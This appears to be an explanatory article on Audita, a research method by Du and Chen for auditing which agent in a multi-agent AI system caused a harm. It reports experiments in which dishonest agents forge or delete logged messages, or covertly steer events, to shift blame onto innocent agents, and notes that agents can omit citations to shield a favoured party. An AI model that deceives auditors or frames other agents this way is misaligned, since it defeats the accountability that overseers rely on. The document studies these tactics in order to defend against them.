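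Some of the simulated accidents are structured like the North and South variant, where either of two commands alone would have caused the harm. Audita gave each command a responsibility of 1/2, while Shapley values had an error of 0.833. Du and Chen based the collection on 42 public reports of robot accidents, but none of those accidents had two sufficient causes, and only one involved a chain of delegation. They took the two-cause structure from legal and philosophical writing, so its frequency among real agents is unknown.

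In another 300 simulated accidents, an outside event did the damage and no agent was at fault. Audita named no agent in these cases, but the language model named one every time, even though its instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. Arslan found a similar pattern in the supply-chain experiment, where agents reporting a problem could leave its suspected origin blank but did so only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time. An investigator who asks a language model "Who caused this?" will therefore probably get a name whether or not anyone was at fault.

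Audita also identified the culprit when the fault was a failure to act, as Checker's was. In 74 accidents that Du and Chen had set aside, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because no agent had sent the required order to halt. Audita blamed only the agent that should have sent it. Unless the researchers listed that silent agent as a suspect, the language model blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, depending on how it read the log.

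Most of this depends on being able to rerun the events. On Who&When's fixed logs, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while the same language model working alone did so in 41.3% to 51.1%.

### Making an innocent agent a cause

Signatures and seals protect the record from forgery. When Du and Chen forged messages in an unsigned copy, an innocent agent was blamed in all 450 attempts, while the verdict from the signed record did not change. Deleting messages does affect a signed record, but Audita then reports a range of scores. If somebody deleted South's promise, North's score would be "between 1/2 and 1", because the surviving evidence would not show whether North had acted alone.

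A dishonest agent can still shift blame without altering the record. Suppose Supplier secretly follows a rule to sell the parts elsewhere if Checker sends its routine stock query, and to deliver them otherwise. Checker sends the query, as its duties require. Without the query, the parts would have arrived, so the query is a cause of the stoppage, and an honest rerun gives Checker a degree of 1. A dishonest agent can also shift blame less directly, by taking a harm that would have happened whatever the victim did and changing the circumstances so that only the victim could have prevented it.

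Du and Chen used these two methods in 600 simulated incidents, and each time the innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1. Audita never found that agent culpable, because it had broken no duty. Their theorems make several guarantees about such cases:

- Audita never finds an agent culpable if its own recorded conduct complied with its duties.
- If dishonest agents raise an innocent agent's score by departing from their declared normal behaviour, there is a certificate that names them. Anyone can check it by rerunning the events with that behaviour restored.
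- Deleting evidence against a guilty agent leaves a visible gap that names the author of the missing messages, so deletion can create doubt but not a clean acquittal.
- Dishonest agents can't use such a certificate to get a rule-abiding agent convicted of shifting the blame.

The protection for innocent agents follows almost directly from the definition of culpability, as Du and Chen acknowledge. It depends on the duties that operators register, and Audita can never find an agent culpable if its operator registers none. It also protects only agents that keep to their duties under pressure. If Supplier sent Planner so many messages that Planner missed a deadline, the breach would be Planner's own and Audita could find Planner culpable. This is a serious gap because language-model agents often make mistakes when others feed them confusing or hostile input.

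Du and Chen also prove that no auditor, human or software, working only from the record can both convict every agent whose error causes harm and clear every agent that followed the rules. Suppose Supplier promises the parts because its steelmaker has confirmed a delivery date, and the steelmaker turns out to be wrong. Supplier followed every rule, but its forecast was false and the line stopped, so the auditor would have to both convict and clear it. To catch every wrong answer, the auditor would have to know the right one, and it could then do the agent's job itself.

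The companies have to decide whether Supplier has a strict duty to deliver or only a duty to take reasonable care. Under a strict duty, Supplier would be in breach even after an honest error or a warehouse fire. Under a duty of reasonable care, it would not, and Assembler would have to bear the loss or insure against it.

### What Audita takes for granted

Audita requires that an investigator be able to rerun the agents exactly. Du and Chen managed this with models they hosted themselves, but only by running one replay at a time, because processing several together changed the rounding of numbers. If the investigator cannot rerun a commercial model exactly, they have to compare how often the harm occurs with and without the suspected cause. To keep the chance of a false accusation below 5%, Audita's formula requires the measured drop in the harm's frequency to exceed the set margin by about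 30 percentage points with 100 reruns of each version, or about 9 points with 1,000. A cause like Supplier's failure to deliver, which changed the outcome completely, can meet that threshold, but many weaker causes would not.

Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. Du and Chen tested this by moving 31% of the coordination outside the record. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not assign any agent too much in 1,200 cases. This is reassuring about unrecorded causes, but excuses can also go unrecorded. If Planner's operator had told Assembler's operator by phone that the haulier was booked, the record might show only that Assembler had cancelled without the required check, and Audita would assign Assembler too much responsibility.

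The citations are another weak point, because each agent writes its own. If Assembler cites only North's promise when it cancels, the gate removes South's promise and South scores 0 instead of 1/2. Assembler could leave out a promise deliberately, to protect a favoured supplier, or through carelessness. An exact rerun without North's promise should expose the omission, since Assembler would still cancel, but a rerun on a commercial model might be inconclusive.

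Audita treats every signature as its owner's conduct, so it assumes that nobody has stolen the keys. Its search is also slow in large cases. It took 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting acts and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each further act. At that rate, 24 acts would take about 18 hours and 30 would take more than six weeks. Audita can also only examine an outcome that becomes true at a particular moment. It could explain why the line stopped on Thursday, but not a gradual loss of business after a year of slightly late deliveries.
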